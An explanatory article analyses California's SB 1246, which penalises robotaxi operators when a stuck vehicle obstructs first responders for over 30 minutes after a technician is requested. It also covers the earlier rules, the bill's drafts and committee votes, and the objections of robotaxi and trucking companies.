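# Reactions to California's 30-minute penalty for robotaxis that block first responders

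## How a stuck robotaxi is moved, and which rules came first

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 1246 (SB 1246) on September 30, 2026. Starting July 1, 2028, the law will allow a court to fine a robotaxi company up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after officials ask the company for a technician.

An autonomous vehicle (AV) can drive itself without a person controlling or monitoring it, and a robotaxi is an AV that carries paying passengers with no human driver on board. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs most of the robotaxis in California. By September 2025 it was making more than a million passenger trips a month in the state, according to *SB 1246* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis of the bill while it was still a draft. Occasionally a robotaxi stops in a traffic lane and cannot start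 moving again. If it is blocking a fire engine, how quickly someone can move it depends mostly on whether they can do so remotely or have to drive to it.

### One blocked fire engine

Suppose a robotaxi turns into a narrow street where firefighters are working, and its software meets something it cannot handle, its data connection drops, or a sensor fails. The vehicle then falls back to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot go on. The operator (the company that runs the vehicles, which the law calls the "manufacturer") has to explain to the state how its vehicles would get clear of traffic after a failure. But *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026 for AVs in regular service, calls for vehicles to leave the lanes only where practicable. That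 may not be practicable in a narrow street with a fire engine in it.

The operator may know about the stop before anyone calls. It has to monitor every driverless vehicle continuously over a data link, which the vehicle can also use to request help. If nothing happens, emergency response officials (dispatchers, police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews) can reach the operator in two ways. A dispatcher can call a dedicated hotline, and a firefighter at the scene can talk to the operator's staff through a voice device on the vehicle.

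A remote assistant usually then tries to free the vehicle. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, whose definitions also apply to commercial service, defines a remote assistant as someone not in the driver's seat who gives the vehicle information, advice or a new goal without driving it. For example, the assistant might see on camera that hoses block the lane ahead and suggest backing up and pulling into the driveway on the right. The software still steers and brakes, so the suggestion works only if the software can carry it out. A vehicle that cannot make sense of hoses and smoke on its own may not manage with advice either.

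A remote driver, by contrast, steers, brakes, accelerates and shifts gear in real time. This could free a vehicle when its software cannot find a way out, but it depends heavily on the connection. At 10 miles an hour a vehicle covers nearly 15 feet every second, so a half-second delay in the video puts it about 7 feet ahead of where the driver sees it. The same delay would not make a suggestion to use the driveway any less useful.

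Remote drivers and remote assistants also need different qualifications. A remote driver needs a DMV permit and three years with a valid license, with at most one violation point and no at-fault crash that hurt someone. A remote assistant needs a valid license and training from the operator for the type of request being handled. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a June hearing, reports that the DMV accepts foreign licenses for remote assistants, which lets operators put these staff outside the United States.

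If the suggestion fails, somebody has to go to the vehicle. The operator can send a tow truck or a local incident technician, which is SB 1246's term for a person who deals with a crash or a stuck vehicle on the spot. A police officer or firefighter who is already there may be able to get in and drive. Every operator has to publish a plan that tells responders how to approach the vehicle, check whether it is still in self-driving mode, find out whether anyone is inside, cut the electrical power, and tow it. The steps before anyone has to travel ought to take a few minutes in total. After that, the delay depends on how long the drive takes in whatever traffic the emergency has caused.

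How much a person at the scene can do depends on the vehicle. Waymo's vehicles have a manual override, which lets someone at the scene take over from the software and move the vehicle or shut it down. Zoox, an Amazon company that builds its own vehicles in Fremont, leaves out the steering wheel, so a firefighter who climbs in cannot steer. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the April rules, makes the same distinction and says that a person drives a stuck vehicle that has manual controls, while a remote driver supports one that has none. A Zoox therefore depends on remote staff and the data connection for longer than a Waymo does. Once those fail, it has to be towed or pushed, and pushing it requires someone who can put it in neutral. According to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), the June draft of the bill would have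 accepted remote staff who can put the vehicle in neutral in place of a manual override. That helps when a Zoox's software can't handle a situation, but not when the vehicle has lost its connection.

The DMV has begun to collect data on how these stops end. Every quarter, operators in commercial service must report how many minutes each immobilized vehicle was stopped, what staff tried first, who finally moved it, and whether it was in the way of an emergency vehicle or interfering with an emergency scene. These reports may well undercount the problem because, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation, the DMV defines an immobilization as a stop in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, in person or remotely. A robotaxi that holds up a fire engine for ten minutes until a remote assistant directs it out of the way might not count, although the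 reporting form does have an entry for vehicles that moved on an assistant's command.

### The rules already in force

Two state agencies license robotaxis. The DMV decides whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. It issues permits first for testing with a driver in the seat, then for testing without one, and finally for regular service, which it calls deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may sell rides, under the same law that governs charter buses and limousines. To offer commercial service, the CPUC requires a company to have a DMV deployment permit, a passenger safety plan, and quarterly data on trips. A company that is still testing may carry members of the public but may not charge them.

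As of July 1, 2026, Waymo was the only company the CPUC had cleared for commercial service. Assembly committees gave conflicting counts of companies with a DMV deployment permit. The Committee on Communications and Conveyance counted three, while nine days earlier the Committee on Transportation had named Waymo as the only one, a few lines after writing "one or two". Six companies had received permits to test without a driver. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that was once Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, lost its driverless permits after one of its vehicles dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and it is no longer in the business.

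Cruise is also part of the reason for the first rules on stuck vehicles. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote to the CPUC about a series of 911 calls over AVs stopped in traffic lanes, some for minutes and some for hours. It suspected that most such stops went unreported because they happened late at night and few people would think to call 911. That August, Cruise vehicles froze at intersections and blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire truck. The Legislature responded with Assembly Bill 1777 (AB 1777), which became law on September 27, 2024 (CalMatters, *AB 1777*, 2024). The DMV wrote the bill's main duties into its regulations in April 2026, and they took effect on July 1.

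AB 1777 deals mostly with how emergency response officials reach a robotaxi's operator. The operator must staff a hotline for them whenever its vehicles are on the road and answer calls within 30 seconds. The voice device on the vehicle must also connect an official within 30 seconds to a person who knows what is happening around the vehicle. The rules set no deadline for moving the vehicle once someone has answered.

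Under the statute's text on FindLaw, the remote operator must be able to immobilize the vehicle, let an official move it, "or" make it move as the official directs. Read literally, the "or" would let a company comply with staff who can only immobilize a vehicle. The Legislature almost certainly didn't intend that, since it wouldn't help when the vehicle is already stuck.

Another part of the law deals with vehicles that are still moving. An official can send the operator an emergency geofencing message, which marks out an area by address, intersection or coordinates and closes it to AVs. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the agency's announcement of the April rules, says that vehicles inside the area must leave and no others may enter. The operator has two minutes to send its fleet the order, a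 limit people often mistake for the time the vehicles have to leave. The DMV's statement of reasons explains that the agency proposed broader wording but withdrew it after commenters objected that it went beyond the statute. A geofence can keep more robotaxis from driving up to a fire, but it does little about one already stuck there, because that vehicle cannot move.

The manual override requirement is also conditional. The DMV's announcement lists access to override systems among the new requirements, but under the regulation, operators must let police and firefighters use an override, and train them, only if the vehicle has one.

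Then there are the notices. Since July 1, 2026 a police officer who sees an AV break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance, which records the alleged violation, the time and place, and the license plate. After a traffic stop the officer leaves the notice in the vehicle with the registration papers, or hands it to a company representative at the scene. The operator then has 72 hours to pass it on to the DMV, or 24 if the officer has marked it for priority review. The company that may have broken the law is thus also the messenger, and the staff of the Assembly Committee on Transportation could not see how the police would check that a notice had arrived. (When there was no traffic stop, the officer sends the DMV a copy directly.)

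A notice carries no set penalty, and the same staff found it unclear what the DMV would do with one. Philip Koopman, an AV safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, was less troubled by the lack of a fine. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, he argued that a ticket of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that counting violations could be enough if the count has consequences. His point about small fines is fair, but his approach depends on the DMV's willingness to act.

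Until April, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. Now it can also cut an operator's fleet, area or hours, or require a person on board. The new rules did not change the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxi companies, as the law blog Inside Global Tech notes. A charter carrier that disobeys the commission commits a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of $1,000 to $5,000, jail time, or both. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance called the existing enforcement options against such carriers robust, but none of them sets a fixed fine for blocking a fire engine.

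AB 1777 and the April deployment rules also don't require an operator to send anyone to a stuck vehicle, and this omission matters more to the engine crew. The DMV evidently expects company staff to turn up, since its notice rules mention a company representative arriving at the scene and its reporting form has an entry for vehicles that a representative drove away. When it applies for a permit, an operator must also describe what its staff will do once a vehicle has come to a minimal risk condition. But each company writes its own plan, and the rules set no deadline for anyone to arrive.

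## What the penalty says and how the 30-minute threshold was set

SB 1246 fills part of that gap. Once it takes effect, an operator must immediately dispatch a local incident technician when an emergency response official asks for one, or when it learns that one of its vehicles has crashed, become stuck or started to block traffic. The law sets no deadline for the technician to arrive. It relies instead on the $10,000 penalty, whose 30 minutes run from the request, so a delay in making the request also delays the penalty.

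### The $10,000 penalty

The enacted text (Chapter 1021, Statutes of 2026), as reproduced by the bill-tracking service GovBuddy, adds the penalty to the Vehicle Code as section 38806. A court may impose up to $10,000 for each AV operating as a commercial vehicle that obstructs or otherwise interferes with an emergency or a police operation for more than 30 minutes. The 30 minutes begin when an official asks for a technician.

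SB 1246 defines an emergency as something sudden and unexpected that calls for immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. It does not define obstruction or interference, so judges will have to decide what counts. A robotaxi blocking the only lane to a fire is clearly an obstruction. One stopped on a fire hose probably interferes even if every engine can get past it. The penalty also covers "law enforcement operations" without requiring an emergency, so it might apply to a routine crash investigation. But a vehicle that delays only buses and commuters does not incur the $10,000 penalty, however long it stays.

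The vehicle must also be operating as a commercial vehicle. Elsewhere, SB 1246 ties that phrase to section 260 of the Vehicle Code, which covers vehicles that carry people for hire, compensation or profit, or are meant mainly to carry goods. That includes driverless trucks but may not include robotaxis giving the free rides allowed during testing. An earlier draft covered any driverless vehicle run "as part of a commercial enterprise", which would have been less open to dispute.

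Emergency response officials can start the 30-minute clock by making the request through the operator's hotline or the voice device on the vehicle. In this part of the law, these officials include traffic control and parking enforcement staff as well as dispatchers, police officers and firefighters.

It is less clear how early officials can request a technician. One provision lets an official ask for one after deciding that remote staff cannot reasonably deal with the problem. Another requires the operator to send one whenever an official or a 911 center asks. The penalty refers only to the time of the request, so a fire captain can probably start the 30-minute count in the first minute. But a captain who knows only the first provision may give a remote assistant ten minutes to try, and those minutes would not count toward the 30.

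The text also does not specify whether an official waiting on hold counts as having made a request. This normally won't matter, because operators have to answer within 30 seconds, but it could matter a great deal if hundreds of vehicles stopped at once and the city's dispatchers all called the same number.

Once the clock starts, it runs until the vehicle is out of the way, whether or not a technician has arrived. If firefighters push the vehicle aside after 29 minutes, the operator avoids the $10,000 penalty even if its technician never set out. The penalty can apply if a technician arrives after ten minutes but needs another 25 to get the vehicle onto a tow truck.

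### A 45-minute blockage without a $10,000 penalty

In this invented case, a robotaxi stops in front of a fire engine in a narrow street.

| Time | Event | Minutes blocked | 30-minute clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The robotaxi stops, and the operator's monitoring system shows it blocking the street | 0 | Not started |
| 2:02 | A firefighter reaches a remote assistant through the voice device | 2 | Not started |
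| 2:04 to 2:15 | The assistant suggests two ways out, and the vehicle can't manage either | 4 to 15 | Not started |
| 2:18 | The fire captain asks for a technician, and the operator sends one | 18 | 0 |
| 2:41 | The technician arrives | 41 | 23 |
| 2:45 | The technician drives the vehicle away | 45 | 27 |

The engine has waited 45 minutes, but only 27 of those minutes count toward the 30-minute limit, so the city cannot seek the $10,000 penalty. If the technician would still have needed 27 minutes to arrive and clear the street, a request at 2:02 would have freed the engine at 2:29, 16 minutes sooner. The city still could not have sought the penalty, because the response would have been within the limit.

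The operator did not have to wait for the captain, however. It knew at 2:00 that its vehicle was blocking the street, and under SB 1246 such notice, "electronically or otherwise", already obliges it to dispatch someone. By sending nobody until 2:18 it arguably broke the law, but it broke a different section, for which the most a court can impose is $5,000. (An operator would no doubt reply that a vehicle isn't immobilized while a remote assistant is still trying to free it. The provision also covers vehicles that merely obstruct emergency access, so that defense looks weak.)

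*Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances, Putting Autonomous Vehicle Companies on the Hook*, an undated press release from the office of Senator Dave Cortese, the bill's author, described penalties for vehicles that block first responders for more than 30 minutes during an emergency. It left out that the 30 minutes are counted from a request, so a reader would reasonably conclude that the blockage in the table incurs the penalty.

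### The $5,000 penalty and the lawsuit

The smaller penalty, up to $5,000 per violation, applies only to section 38801, which deals mainly with dispatching technicians. An operator can violate the section by not sending a technician immediately after a request or after notice of a crash or blockage. During a fleetwide failure, an operator can also violate it by not telling the affected cities and their dispatchers where its vehicles are, or by not sending technicians, where appropriate, to vehicles it cannot free remotely. The technician must be authorized and able to drive the vehicle away or tow it.

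*New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a post by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), describes the smaller fine as applying to "other violations", but the enacted text is narrower. SB 1246 sets no fine for an unanswered hotline, a remote driver without the right license, missing records, or a technician's late arrival. A technician who leaves at once but takes two hours to arrive has satisfied section 38801, and the operator then pays a fine only if the vehicle was obstructing an emergency or police operation and the 30-minute limit had passed.

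For vehicles without manual controls, such as Zoox's, remote staff must be able to put the vehicle in neutral, move it as an official directs, or turn it off. The law enforces this through the permit, as the DMV may not allow the deployment of a vehicle that doesn't comply. The "or" in the list of actions raises the same problem as the "or" in AB 1777.

The text does not prevent a court from imposing both penalties for the same incident. An operator that ignored a request and left its vehicle in front of an ambulance for 40 minutes could therefore face $15,000 in penalties, and possibly more if the court counted several violations of section 38801.

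A city or county must sue to collect the penalty. The city attorney sues over violations inside the city, and the county counsel sues over those in unincorporated areas. The penalty goes to the jurisdiction that brought the case. State agencies, fire departments and people harmed by the delay cannot bring these suits. Violations are not crimes, and local governments keep their other enforcement powers.

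The court may award less than the maximum, or nothing. It must consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, what it led to, whether it interfered with emergency response or traffic, and whether the operator had done it before. It may also consider circumstances beyond the operator's reasonable control. An operator might plead a mobile network outage, for example, or gridlock caused by the emergency itself.

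A city should be able to prove when the request came if a dispatcher made it on a recorded line, but finding out when the technician left will be harder. Operators must record response times and report them to the DMV every quarter, but the DMV publishes only summary statistics for each company. The law lets the DMV share the records with the CPUC but doesn't mention city attorneys, who may have to obtain them through the lawsuit. Since a suit over one $10,000 penalty could easily cost more than it recovers, cities will probably wait until they have several incidents to combine.

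### How the drafts changed

Cortese, a San Jose Democrat who chairs the Senate Transportation Committee, introduced SB 1246 on February 19, 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Judging by the summary on LegiList, the first version concerned DMV permit applications. Cortese rewrote it on March 24, and that draft had no 30-minute grace period for emergencies. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), an analysis for an April hearing, lists a fine of $10,000 per vehicle for any obstruction of an emergency or police operation. Ordinary blockages carried smaller fines. The state could also have suspended, revoked or restricted an operator's permits after three or more violations. That threat might have worried companies more than the fines did, but it is not in the enacted law.

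In the table, a staffing ratio of 1 to 3 means one remote assistant or remote driver for every three robotaxis.

| Draft | Staffing ratio | Technician | Fines for a blocking vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 24 | 1 to 3 | On the scene within 10 minutes | $1,000 after 5 minutes if the vehicle can drive; $5,000 after 30 minutes; $10,000 for any interference with an emergency |
| May 14 amendments | 1 to 5 | On the scene within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time | Deadlines of 5 and 30 minutes for clearing a vehicle remain |
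| Mid-June, before the June 22 hearing | 1 to 5 | On the scene within a maximum time set by the DMV | $1,000 after 5 minutes; more after 30 minutes; $10,000 for any interference with an emergency |
| June 22 amendments | None | "Reasonable" times in DMV guidelines | $10,000, only after 30 minutes from the request |
| Enacted September 30 | None | Dispatched immediately; "reasonable" arrival times in DMV guidelines | Up to $10,000, only after 30 minutes from the request |

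The official summaries make these versions easy to confuse. Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) records the change from 10 to 20 minutes on May 14, and the Senate floor analysis of May 18 includes it. The Assembly Transportation Committee's analysis for June 22 is headed "As Amended May 18" but has no 20-minute rule, so it most likely describes a draft of June 15. It also misprints the middle fine as "$30,00". The next committee's analysis, for July 1, is headed June 15 but describes the bill as amended on June 22. GovBuddy's summary of the enacted law, marked as verified on October 2, still lists a ratio of 1 to 3.

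Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) contains the amendment that created the 30-minute clock but doesn't explain why the committee chose 30 minutes. The number probably came from the earlier drafts. In ordinary traffic, those drafts gave operators 30 minutes to remove an obstructing vehicle that needed a tow truck or someone on the scene, starting when the operator or someone else detected the obstruction. They gave operators no such allowance in an emergency. The amendment applied the 30 minutes to emergencies, started the clock at the request, and removed both fines for ordinary blockages. In the invented case above, the March draft would have exposed the operator to the $10,000 fine from the first minute.

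The requirement to file a lawsuit was also added in June. Cortese and the bill's sponsor, the labor union SEIU California, had wanted cities to enforce the fines much as they enforce traffic violations. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee warned that courts probably wouldn't read the bill that way, because civil penalties generally go through a court, and suggested that Cortese clarify the procedure. In June, the Assembly Judiciary Committee asked for wording that required a civil action and put city attorneys and county counsels in charge.

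### The Assembly Transportation Committee's reasons

The committee gave traffic, overlap with the DMV's new rules, and federal law as its main reasons for cutting the bill back. But it accepted that vehicles interfering with an active emergency were a problem, which is presumably why it kept the $10,000 penalty.

It objected to any fixed arrival time, arguing that road conditions are too unpredictable and that a maximum would set companies up to fail. It cited 194,547 police-reported crashes in California in 2023 and an estimate that Los Angeles drivers lose an average of 87 hours a year to congestion.

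Those figures only weakly support the committee's case. Eighty-seven hours a year is about 21 minutes per working day, or roughly ten minutes on each of two commutes. That is a good argument against the ten-minute deadline in the March draft, but a poor one against 30 minutes, or even 20, for an operator that keeps technicians near the streets where its vehicles run. The crash total works out at about 530 a day across the state, which is almost no help in predicting one trip across one city. Some days are worse than average, but the May draft had allowed for those by letting operators miss the deadline one time in ten.

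The committee also called it unrealistic to fine a company $1,000 because a vehicle had stalled for five minutes and no technician had come. But according to the committee's own summary, the draft would not have imposed that fine. The five-minute limit applied to vehicles that could still drive, and operators had 30 minutes if someone needed to go out to the vehicle.

The committee's own amendment sets a fixed limit of 30 minutes, which is the same in downtown Los Angeles at rush hour as on a desert highway and applies during emergencies, when traffic is often at its worst. The DMV's guidelines, by contrast, must reflect location, road conditions, the type of incident, and the size and concentration of the operator's fleet. The two standards could therefore conflict. If the DMV decides that 50 minutes is reasonable in a rural county, a technician could meet that standard while the operator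 still faced a claim for $10,000, though a judge would probably reduce or waive the fine.

The duplication argument is stronger, at least for data. The DMV's April rules already require reports on immobilized vehicles and driving system failures, and the bill would have added monthly reports on much the same events. The enacted law requires quarterly records instead. It keeps response times but drops the count of incidents that needed manual control, both of which the committee had identified as new items.

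The committee applied similar reasoning to the staffing ratio. Operators would soon have to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds, and the committee preferred to see how they managed before setting staff numbers in law. The evidence for a particular number was thin, and the Senate Committee on Transportation had found studies recommending anything from two to 12 vehicles per person. The Assembly committee relied on a study by Bogg and Birrell, which put the best number at five to seven and found that people supervising only three tended to intervene unnecessarily. Those findings count against the March ratio and support the one the committee was removing.

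But their subjects monitored vehicles continuously, whereas Waymo says its assistants respond only when a vehicle sends a request for help. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 40, although it's unclear how many of those vehicles were on the road at once. A rule about how fast someone answers seems a better test of staffing than a ratio based on a different job. But because that rule measures only how fast someone answers, and the DMV's rules don't require companies to send a technician, it doesn't justify dropping a deadline for technicians.

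The committee noted that the Motor Vehicle Safety Act generally bars states from setting vehicle safety standards that conflict with federal ones. The draft would have had the California Highway Patrol review manual override systems, which the committee considered closer to what federal law covers. The review was also expensive. The Senate Committee on Appropriations expected the bill to cost the Highway Patrol millions of dollars a year. The Senate Judiciary Committee had written in April that preemption was "not an issue", but this did not really contradict the concern about the Motor Vehicle Safety Act, because it was discussing the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill pending in Congress that would override state AV laws.

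The objection is reasonable for a requirement such as a steering wheel, which regulates how a vehicle is built. But fining a company for leaving a vehicle in front of an ambulance regulates what the company does on the road, and the committee did not suggest that existing federal law prevents this. Preemption can therefore explain why the enacted law doesn't require a manual override, but not why the threshold was set at 30 minutes.

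The committee also worried that requiring California driver's licenses could be unconstitutional, because applicants must live in the state and the Supreme Court has been skeptical of residency requirements for jobs. The enacted law requires remote drivers, but not remote assistants, to be in the United States and hold a license valid for driving in California. Waymo says it uses no remote drivers. About half of its on-duty remote assistants work in the Philippines, and the law allows them to stay there.

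### The last changes and the votes

The changes after June were smaller, and some helped the operators. According to the July 1 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance, *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), the $5,000 penalty still covered any violation of an operator's permit or of the regulations behind it. That would have let a city attorney sue over breaches of state permits that had nothing to do with technicians. The enacted version limited the penalty to violations of section 38801.

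The same committee questioned a requirement that outside companies supplying technicians employ at least 50 of them. It observed that if the aim was to clear the street within 30 minutes, a small tow company nearby might do better than a large contractor half an hour away. The enacted law also accepts contractors that use tow operators already working under an agreement with the police or a transportation agency, which may be the summer's most useful amendment for robotaxi companies trying to meet the deadline.

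The DMV must adopt its guidelines on arrival times by July 1, 2028, but the chapter that requires this doesn't become operative until the same day. The DMV can presumably start work earlier, but if it doesn't, operators will have little time to plan their staffing around the new standards. The mid-June draft had called for binding regulations six months before that deadline.

SB 1246 passed comfortably at every recorded stage. Senate committees approved it 8–3 in Transportation, 9–3 in Judiciary and 5–2 in Appropriations. One of the three Judiciary votes against it came from Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represents San Francisco, where most of the reported incidents had taken place. The full Senate passed the stricter May version 27–9 on May 27, the date given in CalMatters' record of the hearings. The Assembly passed the final version 65–11 on August 30. The next day the Senate accepted the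 Assembly's amendments 28–7, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2026).

The weaker penalty thus gained the bill one vote in the Senate, where it already had a majority. The change may have mattered more to Newsom, who had vetoed two AV bills in 2024, one because he thought the DMV could not meet its timeline. He signed SB 1246 a month after the Senate's final vote.

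## How robotaxi companies and their allies responded

Robotaxi companies and their trade groups opposed SB 1246 from the spring of 2026, mostly over provisions that never became law. By July 1, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA), which led the opposition, had accepted a penalty after 30 minutes but still wanted an exception for delays outside a company's control.

### Who opposed the bill

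The Senate Judiciary Committee listed 32 opponents of the bill in April, and by July 1 the Committee on Communications and Conveyance listed 37. Few of them run robotaxis. Zoox and Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, were on both lists, and Tesla had joined by June. At least nine of the others develop driverless trucks, including Aurora, Kodiak and Waabi. The bill covered vehicles that carry goods, and a truck that breaks down on a highway may be far from the nearest technician.

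Honda and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, may have had another reason to object. The committee's staff noticed in July that the bill's rules on fleetwide failures (one event that disables many of an operator's vehicles at once) applied to all AVs, not only commercial ones. The enacted text also covers all AVs, both in those rules and in the general duty to send technicians. Read literally, it could require a carmaker to send someone to a customer's own self-driving car.

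The California Chamber of Commerce, the Bay Area Council and several local chambers also opposed the bill. So did the United Spinal Association, which represents people with spinal cord injuries, even though the March draft would have fined companies whose vehicles blocked ramps and parking spaces for disabled people. The association belonged to a coalition that warned of losing the "mobility" benefits of AVs, and it probably cared more about having robotaxis to ride in than about those fines.

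Waymo opposed the bill, though it was on none of these lists. The lists show only registered positions, but lobbyists can also state positions at hearings, as Waymo's lobbyist Camille Wagner did twice. On June 22, Wagner endorsed AVIA's comments and called for a "few refinements", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026). On July 1, Wagner gave Waymo's position as "oppose unless amended", meaning that Waymo would drop its opposition if legislators made particular changes. Wagner gave no separate reasons, so AVIA's objections are the best guide to what Waymo wanted.

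AVIA had moved to the same position on June 22, after the Assembly Transportation Committee removed the staffing ratio and most of the fixed deadlines. The California Chamber of Commerce and the California Manufacturers and Technology Association had done the same by July 1. Tesla, which was still reviewing the amendments that day, remained opposed outright, as did the Bay Area Council and Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group.

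No later statement by Waymo, Tesla or AVIA has been found, even about the signed law, so their last recorded positions are from July 1. The last amendments met many of the opponents' requests, so some opponents may have become neutral before the final votes in August.

### Waiting for the DMV's rules

The opponents' broadest complaint was about timing. AB 1777's requirements were due to take effect on July 1, 2026, and in April the coalition asked the Legislature to see how they worked before adding more. It called SB 1246 duplicative and contradictory, and said the bill would disrupt companies' existing work to comply. Assemblymember Josh Hoover made the same argument at the hearing on July 1, the day the rules took effect, and said he would vote no.

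Cortese answered that AB 1777 was only a first step. The firefighters' lobbyist added that the bill gave crews access to a manual override only in vehicles that had one.

Waiting made sense where the bill and the DMV's rules overlapped, as they did on data. It would also have produced useful figures from the DMV's new reports on immobilized vehicles. But the DMV's rules don't require companies to send technicians, so experience under those rules couldn't show whether such a requirement works.

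In practice, the companies got much of the delay they wanted. SB 1246 becomes operative two years after AB 1777's requirements did, so the DMV should have nearly two years of quarterly reports before a court can impose the first fine. However, the law doesn't require legislators to look at those reports.

AVIA also objected that SB 1246 had no equivalent anywhere else in the United States. This argument is weaker because robotaxis are uncommon in most other states. The Assembly Committee on Transportation inferred from federal crash reports that AVs run mainly in California, Arizona and Texas, so only two other states may have needed such a law.

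### Arrival times

The March draft's ten-minute deadline for technicians was the easiest provision for opponents to criticize. The coalition called it "arbitrary and infeasible" and cited two figures in support.

The first argument was that some California highways run for more than 60 miles between exits. A footnote cites the stretch of Interstate 40 from exit 50 to exit 78 and gives its length as 63.3 miles. That figure can't be right, because California numbers its exits by mile, so those two should be about 28 miles apart. But driving 28 miles takes around 25 minutes at highway speed, so the 30-minute deadline would still have been practically impossible to meet there.

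The coalition also cited the average commute in the city of Los Angeles, nearly 32 minutes, and thought it unreasonable to expect a technician to arrive faster than that. But commute times are a poor guide to how far technicians would have to drive, because an operator can choose to station them in the neighborhoods where its vehicles carry the most passengers.

Senator Scott Wiener, who voted against the bill in April, shared the companies' concern. "I wish I could get around San Francisco in 10 minutes," he said in a New York Post story reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026).

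These objections were to a deadline that the Legislature later dropped. The 30-minute penalty allows three times as long and applies only when a vehicle interferes with an emergency or a police operation. Traffic still came up on July 1, when Assemblymember Blanca Rubio told Cortese that everything in Los Angeles is 40 minutes away, even if it is only four miles. According to CalMatters' transcript, Cortese replied that a company would not be fined merely because nobody had arrived within 30 minutes, since its vehicle also had to be interfering with first responders. That was correct, but he added that "this isn't something that somebody's running a timer on", and the penalty does depend on a timer. If a robotaxi were blocking a fire engine and help took 40 minutes to arrive, the operator would be over the limit.

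### Staffing ratios and performance standards

AVIA did not want any staffing ratio in the law and, like the Assembly Transportation Committee, preferred to see first how companies handled the 30-second limit for emergency calls. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, made a more general case for performance standards in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), comments it sent to Cortese on April 17. Such standards set the result a company must achieve and let it decide how, including how many staff to use.

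Reason objected that the ratio of assistants to vehicles had nothing to do with how often vehicles need help, which could be measured in requests per hour, trip or mile. Suppose an operator has 300 vehicles on the road, each needs help twice an hour, and each request takes a minute. On average, ten assistants would be busy at any moment, and perhaps 20 could handle the normal peaks. A ratio of one assistant to three vehicles would require 100, even if better software halved the number of requests.

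If all 300 vehicles stopped at once, 20 assistants would have 15 vehicles each, while 100 would have three each. The ratio would therefore provide a reserve, though it would look wasteful on ordinary days. Average requests per hour would not show the need for that reserve, because hours in which everything fails are rare. A performance standard could deal with this, but it would have to measure how a company copes with its worst hour.

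The enacted law is much closer to what Reason wanted than a ratio would be. Operators must have enough communications capacity for the most remote sessions they expect to need at once, and enough staff to respond immediately whenever a vehicle or official needs them. The law makes an exception when a wider telecommunications failure cuts the vehicles off. But each company works out the maximum number of sessions from its own hazard analysis, so a company that doesn't plan for a citywide failure could set the number too low. The DMV can hold up a permit renewal or expansion if a company fails to certify that it complies, but SB 1246 attaches no fine to this requirement.

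Reason also counted the ten-minute deadline among the bill's prescriptive rules. The deadline was rigid, but arguably already a performance standard, because it measured a result and let the company decide how many technicians to hire and where to put them. The 30-minute penalty is arguably one too, since it depends on how long the vehicle stays in the way. Reason's complaint that the deadline ignored geography and traffic is harder to answer, and it also applies to the final penalty, although judges can make allowances.

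To show that performance standards have support from both parties, Reason cited a 1995 act of Congress and a White House circular. These documents direct federal agencies. They are decent evidence of what regulators consider good practice, but they don't bind California.

### Vehicle design

The March draft of the bill threatened Zoox more than most companies because it required every driverless commercial vehicle to have an emergency steering wheel that responders could reach. Zoox's vehicles have no steering wheel, so the company would have had to redesign them or keep them out of commercial service in California. By mid-June the bill required only a way to disable the vehicle, put it in neutral and turn it off. The June 22 amendments let remote staff do this for vehicles without manual controls.

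AVIA welcomed these changes but said on July 1 that the bill still regulated vehicle design, which it considers a federal matter. It believes states should regulate traffic and how companies operate their vehicles, so that manufacturers can build one vehicle for the whole country. Lori Wilson, who chairs the Assembly Transportation Committee, was sympathetic and suggested that first responders take their concerns about manual overrides to Congress and the federal highway safety agency.

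The Legislature replied in the law's findings, which describe the safe operation of vehicles and traffic control as traditional state powers. These findings don't settle the dispute, because a rule about what remote staff must be able to do can still affect how a company builds its vehicles. For example, a Zoox that could not shift into neutral on a remote command might need new hardware.

But AB 1777 already had the same effect, because it set requirements for voice devices and for what remote staff must be able to do. The companies were asking the Legislature to give that law a chance, so their objection in principle to SB 1246 is not very convincing. A better objection is that a second set of similar requirements adds cost without much benefit.

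### Enforcement by cities

The coalition feared that if cities could enforce the bill, each would interpret state permits in its own way. This concern was reasonable for the early drafts, which allowed a city to seek $5,000 for any violation of an operator's permit. AVIA argued that the DMV, unlike a city attorney, has the expertise to judge these violations.

The Committee on Communications and Conveyance found the idea less novel for robotaxis than AVIA suggested. City and district attorneys can already bring cases over violations by charter carriers, which include robotaxi companies. The committee thought the new power might be unprecedented for driverless trucks, which the CPUC does not license.

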